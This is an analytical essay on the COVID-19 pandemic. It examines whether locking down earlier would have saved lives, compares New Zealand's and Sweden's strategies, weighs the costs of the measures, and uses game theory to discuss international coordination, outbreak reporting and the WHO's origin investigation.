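The evidence on trust has the same weakness as the evidence on the Index, because both compare whole countries. Countries where people trust one another also tend to have less corruption and smaller gaps between rich and poor, and any of these could explain why they fared better. Some of the trust surveys were conducted as late as 2021, so a government may have earned trust by handling the pandemic well. National averages also hide differences within countries, which matter in a federation like the United States, where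 each state chose its own measures.

All the factors in Bollyky and colleagues' main breakdown, including trust, left about 60% of the differences in infection rates unexplained. Chance probably explains some of the rest, such as whether an infected traveller went to a crowded party or stayed at home.

The comparisons also can't show what full preparedness would achieve, because no country was fully prepared, according to the Index's makers. And they cover only one disease. Researchers writing for PHCC, a New Zealand public health site, had found that before COVID-19, the share of deaths due to communicable diseases was 4.8% lower for each additional ten points on the Index. Laboratories that made little visible difference in 2020 might help a great deal against a germ that spreads more slowly or is easier to contain.

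### Finding out in advance that a plan will fail

Cygnus shows that an exercise can reveal a serious weakness years in advance. But an exercise based on the same assumptions as a plan is unlikely to show that those assumptions are wrong. If all the participants assume that the disease can't be stopped, they won't notice that the country lacks the means to try.

Researchers could begin with reports of exercises held before 2020 and check which of each country's failures in the pandemic the exercises had predicted. They could then try harder tests. Outsiders might choose the disease and keep it secret until the day, and ministers might have to make the decisions themselves. An unannounced drill might require a health authority to deliver masks to every care home in a city within 48 hours, or to trace the contacts of 500 volunteers. Outbreaks of measles, cholera and influenza are frequent enough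 for researchers to check whether authorities that do badly in these tests also do badly in real outbreaks.

Research should examine which of these tests can show, before an emergency, that a plan would fail, and whether any of them predicts failure better than a country's wealth and quality of government do.

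## Would different decisions have changed the course of the pandemic?

Better plans would have saved lives in 2020 only if they had led to different decisions and those decisions had changed how the virus spread. To test that, researchers need a counterfactual that names a decision, a date and the people who could have made the decision. "Governments should have acted sooner" is too vague. The people named must have had the powers, staff and money to act, and good reason to do so given what they knew or could easily have found out. The counterfactual also needs a mechanism, a chain of steps from the changed decision to the changed outcome that evidence can support or undermine. Everything else stays as it was, except where the changed decision would have altered it.

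British ministers could have ordered the first lockdown on 16 March 2020 instead of 23 March without needing hindsight, because SAGE had warned them on 13 March. People who stay at home meet fewer others, so fewer catch the virus, and about three or four weeks later fewer die. A lockdown on 2 March is much harder to defend as a counterfactual. Britain had tested too few people by then to know how far the virus had spread, so the decision to examine would be the one about testing.

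### What a week is worth

If infections double every *T* days, waiting *d* days multiplies them by 2^(*d*/*T*). With a doubling time of three days, a week's delay multiplies them by 2^(7/3), or about five. Acting a week earlier should then reduce infections and deaths by about 80%.

The UK Inquiry's estimate of 23,000 fewer deaths is much lower than that. It is based on a model by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They divided the people of each English health service region by age and stage of infection, treated care homes separately, and fitted the model to data on deaths, hospital beds, virus tests and antibodies. Then they simulated the first wave again with earlier measures. Modelled deaths up to 1 July fell from 48,600 to 25,600, a reduction of 23,000, or 47% (the Inquiry gives 48%). The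 range for the lower death toll is 15,900 to 38,400, so the reduction could be between 21% and 67%.

The reduction is smaller than 80% partly because cases probably doubled a little more slowly than every three days. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, found that confirmed cases in England at first grew by about 21% a day. At that rate, cases double every 3.6 days and increase 3.8-fold each week, which would make the reduction 74%.

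Care homes probably account for much of the rest. They had 28% of the deaths, and in the model infections inside them kept rising during the lockdown, because staff cannot keep their distance from the people they wash and feed. If an earlier lockdown had prevented 74% of deaths elsewhere but none in care homes, total deaths would have fallen by 53%. Assuming no benefit to care homes is too pessimistic, since a smaller epidemic outside would have reached fewer of them, but the 53% is close to the model's result.

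Another possible explanation is that growth had already slowed before the lockdown. On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance, and Arnold and colleagues found that growth then slowed to about 6% a day. If the lockdown had started a week earlier but the advice had not, it would have avoided only a week of slow growth. A rough calculation with their growth rates then gives a reduction of about 40%.

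But besides an earlier lockdown, the estimate assumes that the voluntary measures came a week earlier, on 9 March. The Office for Statistics Regulation, Britain's statistics watchdog, reported this in a letter to the Inquiry, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, after checking with Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers. The watchdog also objected to the Inquiry's claim that modelling had "established" the figure.

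The dates seem to me a more serious problem than the wording, which was the complaint the press mostly reported. Ministers could have decided on a 16 March lockdown using only what they knew at the time. But to advise people on 9 March to keep apart, four days before SAGE's warning, they would have had to rely on February's evidence. Several Asian governments had shown that this was possible, but it is a different decision from the one in the Inquiry's summary. Bringing forward only the lockdown would presumably have saved fewer than 23,000 people.

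The Inquiry's secretary conceded in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was "too definitive". Connah added that the published study had not made clear the assumption about voluntary measures, and that Hallett's conclusion about timing rested on all the evidence she had heard, not just the model.

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two long-standing critics of lockdowns, argued that the model explores a hypothetical scenario and cannot show what would have happened, that it mixes the effects of legal orders with those of voluntary changes, and that the study was not peer-reviewed (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). The model does mix these effects, but the study was published in a peer-reviewed journal, *Science Translational Medicine*, in July 2021.

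The estimate also covers only the first wave. The BBC pointed out that the Inquiry did not claim Britain's toll for the whole pandemic would have been lower. Knock and colleagues warned that unless the government had also acted earlier in the autumn, an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, presumably because fewer people would have been immune.

### Other models of the same week

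Arnold and colleagues estimated that starting both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier would have led to 34,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 June. Their method is much simpler than Knock's. They multiplied each day's cases by a growth factor, changed the dates on which the factor fell, and assumed that deaths were a fixed share of confirmed cases, so deaths fall by the same proportion as cases. The method does not model care homes, which probably explains much of the gap between the two estimates.

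In May 2020, during the first wave, Pei, Kandula and Shaman estimated how many infections and deaths the United States would have averted by acting earlier. According to Arnold and colleagues, the estimate was that the same measures taken one week earlier would have averted 57% of reported infections and 54% of reported deaths by 3 May, and taken two weeks earlier, 89% of both. Acting one week earlier would thus have cut deaths by a factor of about 2.2, and acting another week earlier by a further factor of 4.2, which suggests that the virus was spreading faster in early March than just before the measures took hold.

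The Johns Hopkins review *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* found the study of limited use for policy because it combined all the measures, and concluded that the results applied mainly to big cities. The study also relied on reported cases from spring 2020, when many sick Americans could not get a test. The study is now best read as a record of what modellers could say at the time.

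| Estimate | Place | What moves a week earlier | Fall in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic, three-day doubling | Any | All measures | 80% |
| Arnold and colleagues | England | Voluntary measures and lockdown | 74% |
| Pei, Kandula and Shaman | United States | All measures | 54% |
| Knock and colleagues | England | Voluntary measures and lockdown | 47% |

In the models, acting a week earlier makes a large difference, but they are all built on the assumption that people would have cut their contacts just as sharply then. People stay at home partly because they are afraid, and a week earlier there were fewer deaths in the news.

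### Did the orders do the work?

If fear accounts for much of the fall in infections, a lockdown might do less than it seems to. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) points out that deaths would rise before a lockdown and fall afterward even if lockdowns did nothing, because governments impose such a drastic measure only while cases or deaths are still rising, and every wave ends eventually. The usual argument for lockdowns relies on this pattern, which appeared in country after country. Deaths also lag infections by weeks, so they could still be rising after infections had begun to fall.

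Researchers have to work backwards from deaths to find out when infections peaked. The median time from infection to death was about 23 days, but the delay varied widely. Wood (2020), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, looked for the smooth curve of daily infections that, given this range of delays, best fit recorded hospital deaths. Fatal infections were already falling before Britain locked down. In Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, they began to fall only a day or two later.

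Wood and colleagues later did the same for ten European countries. Infections began to fall at the time of a lockdown in only two cases, Belgium's first lockdown and Italy's second. In the others, the decline began before the lockdown or without one. A large survey in England, which asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had started, puts the English peak slightly earlier still.

They also reran Knock's model. The original let the contact rate change direction only at twelve chosen dates, all of which were dates of government decisions. When they replaced this with a flexible curve, the model put the peak of infections before the lockdown. They also changed several other constants in the model, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. A smooth curve can make a sudden drop appear to begin earlier than it did, but Wood tested for this and found that the timing held.

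Evidence from London gives some support to the idea that people acted first. According to Knock and colleagues, the epidemic began about two weeks earlier in London and the South East than in the rest of England. At 3.8-fold growth a week, that head start should have given London about fourteen times as many infections. But dividing London's death rate by its lower fatality rate implies an infection rate a little under twice the national average. Londoners may have begun avoiding each other sooner, although the virus could also have spread faster in other regions once it arrived.

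Despite these findings, the lockdown could still have prevented most of the infections to come, even if it began just after the peak. If the reproduction number, *R* (the average number of people each infected person infects), stays below 1, each current infection leads to 1/(1 − *R*) infections in total, counting itself. That is 20 infections at an *R* of 0.95, but about three at 0.68, Knock's estimate for the middle of the first lockdown. Wood and colleagues accept that lockdowns probably made waves subside faster. They claim only that lockdowns were mostly unnecessary for making infections start to fall, a narrower claim than many of the people who cite them suggest.

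Government action also helped to bring infections down. Britain advised people to keep apart on 16 March and began closing schools and public places on 20 March. *Better strategies for containing COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 25 countries, dates the sustained fall in Britain's *R* from 20 March and in America's from 13 March, the day of the national emergency declaration. If that is right, milder measures caused much of the fall. Introducing all the measures a week earlier would still have saved many lives, so Wood's results weaken the case for the stay-at-home order more than the case for acting quickly.

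On this point, the critics and the Inquiry agree more than the public argument suggests. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that earlier restrictions might have made the March lockdown shorter or unnecessary. It found that a short "circuit breaker" in late September or early October might have done the same for England's November lockdown. Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly that autumn and avoided a nationwide lockdown. GB News' *'Draconian' lockdowns could have been avoided entirely, damning Covid inquiry report finds* quotes Hallett as saying that the Inquiry "does not advocate for national lockdowns, far from it". The critics still disagree with the Inquiry's view that ministers had no acceptable alternative to lockdown by 23 March.

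Critics also cite meta-analyses. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) cites one that found lockdowns cut COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average, and calls it "simply not credible" that one extra week would have cut them by nearly half. But such meta-analyses generally compare strict rules with milder ones, so the 3% excludes any effect of the milder measures. They also include lockdowns that came late, when there were fewer deaths left to prevent. A small average effect is therefore compatible with a large effect from acting early, though it is a reason to doubt that a stay-at-home order adds much once people are already being careful.

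The effect of locking down a week earlier also depends on whether people are already reducing their contacts. *Estimating time-dependent contact*, a model of the epidemic on the island of Ireland, found that earlier lockdowns would have cut hospital admissions substantially in most scenarios. The exception was starting the second lockdown a week earlier, which had an inconclusive result. People had already been reducing their contacts before that lockdown began.

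The evidence on single measures is weaker, because governments usually introduced several within days of each other. Knock and colleagues cite international studies that ranked them differently. Some put curfews, lockdowns and limits on gatherings first, while another put school closures and limits on internal travel first. In their own model, only national lockdowns consistently brought *R* below 1 in England. The six-person limit on gatherings and the local tiers of restrictions introduced that autumn did not. Halving contact between care-home residents and the general population would have made little difference to deaths in the homes.

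### Elimination, and Sweden's lighter rules

New Zealand and Australia pursued elimination, stopping all local spread and keeping the virus out at the border. Sweden relied mostly on advice, with some legal restrictions such as limits on gatherings. Its approach gave a rare chance to check a model's prediction. A team at Imperial College London had projected about 35,000 deaths in the first wave if Sweden adopted distancing short of a lockdown. Fewer than 6,000 people died, as Wood and colleagues point out, so the model greatly overestimated deaths without a lockdown.

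Sweden had several times as many COVID-19 deaths per head in 2020 as Norway and Finland, which are similar in many ways and acted faster. But by the end of 2022, its excess mortality was low by European standards. Whether Sweden counts as a success therefore depends on which countries it is compared with and the end date chosen. Its official commission reported in February 2022 that the no-lockdown approach had been broadly right, but that the government should have acted faster and done more at the start.

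About 12,000 more New Zealanders would have died from 2020 to 2022 if the country had had Germany's rate of excess deaths. But New Zealand is remote, the virus arrived there late, and the government could close the border by controlling a few airports and ports. A country that thousands of lorries enter every day could not easily have done the same.

Tony Blakely, who chaired the first of the New Zealand Royal Commission's two inquiries, told the Science Media Centre (2024) that it had met 1,600 people and received 13,000 submissions. The microbiologist Siouxsie Wiles, in comments also published by the Centre, summarised its findings as showing that New Zealand had better health and economic results than most rich countries and spent less time in lockdown than many. Elimination therefore did not always mean more restrictions, because people could go to work, school and concerts while the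 virus was absent.

New commissioners with a broader remit wrote the second report, *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026). RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026) says they judged the government's approach largely balanced, but the move away from elimination "far from smooth". Auckland's lockdown in late 2021 went on longer than necessary. The city spent more than six months in lockdown altogether, according to Scoop's *Government Receives Final COVID Inquiry Report*. The next government's press release, *COVID-19 Inquiry released* (2026), stresses that public debt from the response leaves less room to respond to another shock, and that spending drove up house prices. The debt is real, although that government's ministers had reason to dwell on their predecessors' mistakes.

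Australia's independent inquiry, which reported in October 2024, found that the country had done well by international standards, but that trust had fallen and that people might not accept many of the same measures again.

Elimination was partly a bet that a vaccine would arrive. Wood and colleagues ask what Britain's strategy would have been without one. The question is even harder for New Zealand, which would have had to keep its border closed indefinitely or eventually let the virus in. They call it unscientific to think that distancing could eliminate an endemic disease. That is surely right for the world as a whole, but New Zealand kept the virus out for long periods, and nearly all its adults could get vaccinated before it spread widely. The Royal Commission now recommends presenting elimination as temporary, according to the Science Media Centre's *Covid inquiry phase two*. Public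 health researchers writing for PHCC want the country to remain able to pursue elimination in the most severe pandemics.

### Counting what the measures cost

A counterfactual based only on deaths from the virus will nearly always favour stricter measures, because it leaves out their other effects, such as lost output. British output fell by a quarter between February and April 2020, according to the Inquiry's first report as quoted by UnHerd (2024). Part of that fall would have happened without the measures, because people afraid of infection would have avoided places such as restaurants.

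Wood and colleagues attempt a full comparison of costs and benefits for Britain. They subtract the deaths that occurred from the 500,000 that modellers had predicted with minimal measures, and get at most about 300,000 lives saved. At ten years of life each, that is 3 million life-years. They put the extra borrowing and lost output at £1 trillion, or about £330,000 for each life-year saved. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which decides what treatments the health service pays for, usually allows about £30,000 per life-year.

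The weak point in this calculation is the £1 trillion loss, because the pandemic itself may have caused some of it. At £30,000 a year, 3 million life-years are worth £90 billion, so the measures would pass the test only if they caused less than 9% of the loss. That seems unlikely, even if voluntary caution did most of the damage. However, the calculation understates the benefits of the measures because it leaves out people who would have survived with lasting illness. It also covers the whole response, so it does not show whether a particular week of lockdown was worthwhile.

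Poverty shortens lives as well. After the 2008 financial crisis, the gap in life expectancy between the richest tenth of English areas and the rest widened. Wood and colleagues equate this with a loss of 9 to 12 million life-years across the UK, several times what they think the COVID-19 measures could have saved. But years of cuts to public spending followed the crisis and may have done much of the harm. A government that responds differently to its pandemic debts might avoid some of that harm.

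The losses of schooling and liberty are harder to value, because there is no agreed way to weigh a month of a child's schooling against a year of an old person's life. The Inquiry found that ministers had not properly considered how closing schools would affect children, and that lockdowns delayed treatment for other illnesses and made inequality worse. At times the rules allowed people to leave home for only about an hour a day.

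Acting early can reduce these costs too. Arnold and colleagues estimate that if England had introduced measures a week earlier, it could have brought infections down to the same level with 35 days of lockdown instead of 69. If so, ministers who delayed to protect the economy and people's freedom ended up harming both more. The saving would last only if the government then kept infections low by other means, such as testing and tracing.

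### Judging with hindsight, from one pandemic

Everyone who judges these decisions now knows how the pandemic went, so their judgments may be affected by hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once you know it. In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and asked how likely each possible ending had been. People who had been told the result rated it as more likely than people who hadn't, even when he asked them to ignore what they had been told.

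The bias can also make a lucky decision look like a good one. On 19 December 2021, British government modellers strongly suggested that another lockdown was needed because of the Omicron variant. Ministers didn't impose one, and far fewer people needed hospital beds than the main projections had implied. That is evidence against the projections, but it doesn't prove the decision was sound. The Inquiry notes that the result would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants. A fair judgement of the decision depends on how likely that seemed in December, not on how severe Omicron turned out to be.

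In hindsight, it is also easy to overlook that delaying a disruptive measure to learn more about a disease is sometimes the best choice. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* argues that an epidemic growing as fast as COVID-19 leaves effectively no time for this, at least until other measures have slowed it. In March 2020, infections could have grown more than tenfold during two weeks spent gathering evidence.

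A single pandemic also gives few independent tests. Nearly 200 governments responded, but they watched and copied each other, and many locked down within the same two weeks. They all faced the same virus, which spared most children, and vaccines arrived within a year. If a vaccine had taken ten years, Sweden's approach might look wise and New Zealand's reckless. Researchers cannot tell from 2020 alone how often each strategy would work.

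Structured expert judgement can help with some of this. In a Delphi study, a coordinator could give each expert the same documents, all dated before the decision. The experts would privately estimate how many people would die under the actual decision and under the alternative, giving a range and their reasons. Between rounds they would see the others' arguments without names, so a famous professor would have less sway than in a committee.

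In her public inquiry, by contrast, Hallett relied partly on what she called "the consensus of the evidence" that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. Her witnesses spoke in public, many had taken part in the decisions, and many knew the same few models. Their agreement may therefore be weaker evidence than it appears.

Delphi does not remove these problems, since its experts may have learned from the same models, and reading documents from the time will not make them forget how the pandemic ended. Researchers could disguise the country and change some details of the disease. They could include test questions with known answers, such as how many people entered hospital in an unnamed region over the following two weeks, and give more weight to experts who do well. The spread of answers may be more useful than the average. If well-informed experts' estimates still differ tenfold after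 three rounds, researchers should not publish a single number.

A research programme could start with a short list of decisions: Britain's lockdown date, England's decision not to impose a circuit-breaker lockdown, New Zealand's border closure and the WHO's reluctance to presume that the virus spread between people. For each, one team could run at least two epidemic models built on different assumptions, another could compare similar places that chose differently, and a Delphi panel could make its estimates before seeing either set of results. All three groups would have to assess exactly the same decision on the same date, which is easy to get wrong, as the dispute over 9 and 16 March shows. They would also have to count the same costs. The aim would be to find out which decisions still appear to have changed the pandemic's course when studied using methods with different weaknesses, and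 which appear to have done so only in one kind of model.

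## Where did coordination between states fail, and where did it work?

New Zealand kept the virus out with its own border controls, but it depended on Chinese officials to stop the virus from leaving Wuhan, just as every country later depended on laboratories in southern Africa to spot the Omicron variant. Economists call something a global public good if all countries benefit from it whether or not they helped pay for it, and containing an outbreak at its source is a standard example. The economists Scott Barrett and Todd Sandler stress that how easily countries can cooperate depends on how their separate efforts combine. Sandler (2023), in slides for a United Nations meeting, lists eight ways efforts can combine. The three simplest cover most of what states needed from one another in the pandemic.

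### Sums, weakest links and best shots

In the table, *q*₁ to *q*ₙ are the efforts of *n* countries, and *Q* is the amount of the good that all of them get.

| What counts | Formula | Pandemic example |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of efforts | *Q* = *q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ | Reducing infections worldwide, because each one gives the virus a chance to mutate |
| The weakest effort | *Q* = min(*q*₁, …, *q*ₙ) | Reporting outbreaks before they spread |
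| The best effort | *Q* = max(*q*₁, …, *q*ₙ) | Sequencing the genome of a new virus |

When an outcome depends on the sum of countries' contributions, each country is tempted to let the others pay. Suppose a programme costs 10 and brings a benefit of 1 to each of 100 countries. The world gains 100, but a country that pays for the programme alone gets back only 1. When the outcome depends on the best single effort, one willing country is enough. If a large country would gain 20 from the same programme, it will pay the 10 out of self-interest, and the others will benefit for free if it shares the result.

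When the outcome depends on the weakest link, extra effort by the strongest countries achieves nothing. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) opens with SARS. In late February 2003 an infected doctor from Guangdong, the Chinese province where the disease had appeared the previous November, spent one night on the ninth floor of a Hong Kong hotel. He infected at least 16 people, including a tourist from Toronto, a flight attendant from Singapore and a businessman who went on to Vietnam. By May there were 7,000 cases in 30 countries.

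Even if each country is likely to report a dangerous outbreak promptly, it can be unlikely that all of them will. Suppose 20 countries each have such an outbreak in the coming decades, and each has a 95% chance of reporting it promptly. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 20 do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For that probability to reach 90%, each country would need to be about 99.5% reliable.

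*The Corona-Pandemic* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) describes laboratory experiments that suggest even identical countries may manage poorly, although in theory they should do well because none of them gains by being the weak link. Each player picks a number from 1 to 7, representing how hard a country tries to control the virus. A player who picks *x* when the lowest number in the group is *m* earns 60 + 20*m* − 10*x*. If everyone picks 7, everyone earns 130. A player who picks 7 while someone else picks 1 earns only 10, whereas picking 1 guarantees 70. As the players repeat the game, the average choice falls below 2.

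Picking 1 guarantees 70, while picking 2 earns 80 if nobody else picks 1 and 60 if somebody does. Picking 2 is therefore better only if the chance that nobody else picks 1 is above one half. In a group of eight, that means each of the other seven must be at least 91% likely to avoid picking 1, so a small doubt about each player is enough to make the lowest effort the sensible choice for all of them.

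Governments have advantages over the players, since they can talk, sign treaties and pay each other. They eradicated smallpox, which was also a weakest-link problem. But governments also differ from one another far more than the players do. A poor country may rationally prefer less virus control than a rich one, because each unit of control costs it more. Caparrós and Finus show that rich countries then have to pay the poor one to do more, because agreeing to coordinate isn't enough.

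I doubt that the pure weakest-link formula fits the later pandemic, though Caparrós and Finus apply it to distancing and masks as well. New Zealand had fewer deaths than expected while Bulgaria had over a thousand extra per 100,000 people, so the worst performer did not set the result for everyone. Sandler's "weaker link" form, in which the lowest efforts matter most but don't decide everything, seems closer. Closing the border also makes a country less dependent on other countries' efforts. In one of the experiments, players who could exclude others from their group reached the best outcome. The weakest-link formula fits best at the start, when one unreported outbreak can still spread to every country.

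### When does it pay to report?

A government that finds an outbreak can report it or keep quiet. If it reports, it receives aid worth *A* and loses *L* as other countries restrict trade and travel. If it keeps quiet, there is a probability *p* that the outbreak comes to light anyway, and then it loses *L* plus an extra penalty *R* for having concealed it. Reporting is therefore worth *A* − *L*, and silence is worth −*p*(*L* + *R*) on average. Rearranging, the state gains by reporting when

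*A* + *pR* > (1 − *p*)*L*.

With invented values of 100 for *L*, 5 for *A* and 20 for *R*, reporting is the government's better option only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 79%. The table shows how far that threshold falls when one value changes.

| Change | Reporting pays if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Aid rises from 5 to 30 | 58% |
| Extra penalty rises from 20 to 60 | 59% |
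| Losses fall from 100 to 50 | 64% |

Without aid or an extra penalty, the left side is zero. Reporting is then never worthwhile unless exposure is certain, because a government that stays silent loses at most what it would have lost by reporting.

The formula leaves out the harm an outbreak does at home while officials hide it, which is a reason to report even without aid or penalties. It also assumes that a country hiding an outbreak escapes restrictions until someone exposes it. Malani and Laxminarayan's later model, *Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks*, treats the decision as a signalling game in which a government has private but imperfect evidence. It finds that not all sanctions discourage reporting. One possible reason is that if other countries already restrict travel from places they merely suspect, a country that stays silent already bears part of *L* and has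 less to lose by reporting.

The best evidence on whether this describes real governments comes from meningitis. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) used reports to the WHO from 54 African countries. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a $55 vaccine, which many could not afford, and gave particular attention to travellers from affected countries. Both measures raised *L*. From 1996, an international group supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic, which raised *A*.

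While only the Saudi rule was in force, an additional 5% of the countries, or nearly three a year, stopped reporting any meningitis, compared with the earlier trend. Once countries could get vaccine by reporting cases, about 6% more countries a year did so. The fall in reporting was concentrated outside the "meningitis belt", the region where epidemics are common. Countries in the belt could hardly claim to have no cases, so *p* was already high for them.

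Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no such pattern. With measles as a control, the effect of the vaccine supply remained, but the effect of the Saudi rule shrank to 3.4% and became only marginally significant. The WHO also standardised meningitis reporting around when the vaccine arrived, which probably explains some of the increase. The evidence that rewards encourage countries to report cases is therefore stronger than the evidence that penalties for reporting discourage them. The study also measured whether a country reported any cases in a year, but in a pandemic, delays of a few weeks matter.

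### Wuhan, January 2020

China had little to gain from outside help (*A* was close to zero) because it had its own laboratories, doctors and money. The International Health Regulations set no penalty for late notification, so the cost of being found out (*R*) was mainly embarrassment. The losses from reporting an outbreak (*L*) were potentially enormous. With these values, the formula predicts that China would stay silent unless it was nearly certain to be found out.

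News of the outbreak was public by 31 December, but the fact that the virus spread between people stayed hidden for another three weeks. It could not stay hidden for long, because Thailand confirmed a case on 13 January and more infected travellers were bound to follow. In the formula, reporting is a single yes-or-no choice, but officials also choose when to report. An official who expects exposure in two weeks may still prefer to stay silent until then, particularly if the outbreak might die out on its own.

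The person deciding may also be protecting his own career rather than the country's interests, since a city official who embarrasses his superiors puts his job at risk whatever the effect on China's trade. Down To Earth's *COVID-19, seven years on* recalls the secrecy of those weeks and the repression of Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor whom the police reprimanded after he had warned colleagues. It is still unclear how much of the delay came from local officials and how much from the national government. This matters for reform because a compensation fund paid to the national treasury would not help a city health official who fears his superiors.

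### Omicron and the cost of honesty

In November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa found a variant with an alarming number of mutations and quickly shared its genome with the world. *Omicron*, a journal article on the reaction, reports that Britain was the first to ban flights from the region and that other countries followed. The United States restricted entry from southern Africa on 26 November. *Critical national response in coping with Omicron variant* reports that the first Omicron carrier identified there had returned from South Africa four days earlier.

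The next day, South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO) said in *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* that the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". It added that other countries had detected new variants in people with no recent link to southern Africa, and that the reaction to those countries had been starkly different. Gavin's *Omicron Travel Bans Will Hinder U.S. Africa Policy* called the restrictions a "brutal blow" to the region's economies and morale. *The End of the Beginning?* notes the damage to tourism in particular, and adds that southern African patients were often among the last to get the updated vaccines that their data had made possible. In the formula, *L* was large and *A* was almost zero for South Africa's honest reporting.

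A ban might still be worthwhile if it kept the variant out. If it stops nine of every ten infected travellers and cases double every three days, the local epidemic starts with a tenth as many cases and catches up in about ten days. Ten days can help a hospital or a vaccination campaign, but only if the government is ready to use them. Britain lifted its ban on 15 December, by which time Omicron was already dominant there.

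The case for acting early on an uncertain warning applies to variants as well as to new viruses, so condemning every precaution taken that week would be inconsistent. But governments could have chosen a precaution that applied to all countries, as the United States did on 6 December when it began to require a negative test from all international travellers. Such a rule does not single out the country with the best laboratories. A ban on a few countries seems to do little harm to the government that imposes it, because the harm falls on the reporting country and on whoever needs the next warning.

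WHO officials warned that the bans could deter countries from reporting future variants (The Washington Times, 2021). Such deterrence would fit the theory, but there is little direct evidence of it, and unreported variants are hard to count. South Africa's own behaviour also fits the theory badly, because it had strong selfish reasons to wait for another country to find Omicron first but reported it anyway. An article published by SAMRC, South Africa's medical research council, contrasts this openness with China's withholding of information about SARS in 2002. The scientists presumably shared the genome because their profession expects it, and that norm may do more to encourage reporting than any fund would.

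### Masks, ventilators and missing leaders

Many countries restricted exports of masks and health equipment in the spring of 2020, and Caparrós and Finus note that some did so even within the European Union. This was understandable, since each government's own nurses were short of masks and it could not count on buying more abroad. But a country that expects others to stop exporting has a reason to stop first, which worsens the shortage for countries that don't make their own supplies.

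Export bans are most wasteful for reusable equipment. Suppose two countries each own 5,000 ventilators, and each needs 8,000 during its worst month and 2,000 the rest of the time. If their peaks come two months apart, they can cover both by lending each other 3,000. If both ban exports, each is 3,000 short at its peak while 3,000 sit unused in the other. The first country to lend must trust that it will get its ventilators back, and few health ministers would have trusted that in March 2020. European countries later cooperated more, shipping respiratory equipment and even patients across borders and discussing joint borrowing.

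Groups of large economies are natural forums for arranging such exchanges. The foreign ministers of the G7, a group of rich democracies, failed to agree on a joint statement in March 2020 because the United States wanted it to say "Wuhan virus". The leaders of the G20, which includes China, held an emergency video summit on 26 March and promised to do whatever it took, but mostly added up what each country was already spending at home. The first paper in *Challenges of Global Governance Amid the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Bernes, Brozus and colleagues), a collection from thirteen policy institutes, is titled "The Failure of G20". The collection's overview attributes the weakened response in the WHO, the G20 and the UN to growing tension between the United States and China and a lack of leadership.

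The UN Security Council's slower response to COVID-19 than to Ebola is a rough measure of the damage to coordination between states. In 2014 the Council called Ebola a threat to international peace about six weeks after the WHO declared an emergency. It took five months to pass its first resolution on COVID-19, which asked warring parties for a ceasefire, partly because the United States and China could not agree on whether to mention the WHO. During those months, President Trump announced that the United States, the WHO's largest contributor, would leave the organisation. The comparison somewhat favours the Ebola response, because no permanent member of the Council was accused of starting that epidemic.

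Alemanno (2020) observed in *Taming COVID-19 by Regulation* that governments which had refused to cooperate still ended up with much the same distancing policy. Better leadership might therefore have changed little about lockdowns except how quickly they came. It could have changed much more on equipment and borders, where one country's choice directly harms another.

### An investigation that needs the host's consent

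In May 2020 the WHO's member states called for a search for the source of the virus. A joint team of Chinese and international experts worked in China in early 2021, and the WHO later set up a standing group of 27 scientists, known as SAGO, to continue the search. Neither the team nor SAGO could compel anyone to hand over evidence.

SAGO's findings appear in WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). It considered four explanations:

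- the virus passed to people from wild animals, directly or through another species
- it escaped by accident during fieldwork or from a laboratory
- it arrived in Wuhan on imported frozen products
- scientists altered it deliberately, and it then escaped

SAGO found nothing new to support the frozen-product theory, and no scientific evidence favouring deliberate manipulation over natural mutation and recombination. It judged that the available data best supported an animal origin. The Huanan market played a significant part in early spread, and genetic traces show which wild animals were on sale there, but the virus may have first reached people somewhere else. Its closest known relatives, from bats in China and Laos, are too genetically different to be the direct source. SAGO could neither establish nor rule out a laboratory accident because it had not seen the records.

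According to a WHO news release (2025), China had not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. This refusal is only weak evidence of a laboratory leak, though people often take it as a sign of one. The missing animal data bear on whether the pandemic began in the wildlife trade, and an origin in a poorly regulated trade would also embarrass the government. Under either explanation, sharing the data would bring China little benefit and some risk of blame.

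Besides wanting more from China, SAGO asked Germany and the United States for information, including data behind government reports on the virus's origin, but it did not receive everything it needed. It had no original raw data from any source. Politics also affected the group itself. The Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members asked the WHO not to list them as authors, and a fourth member made the same request and resigned. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin.

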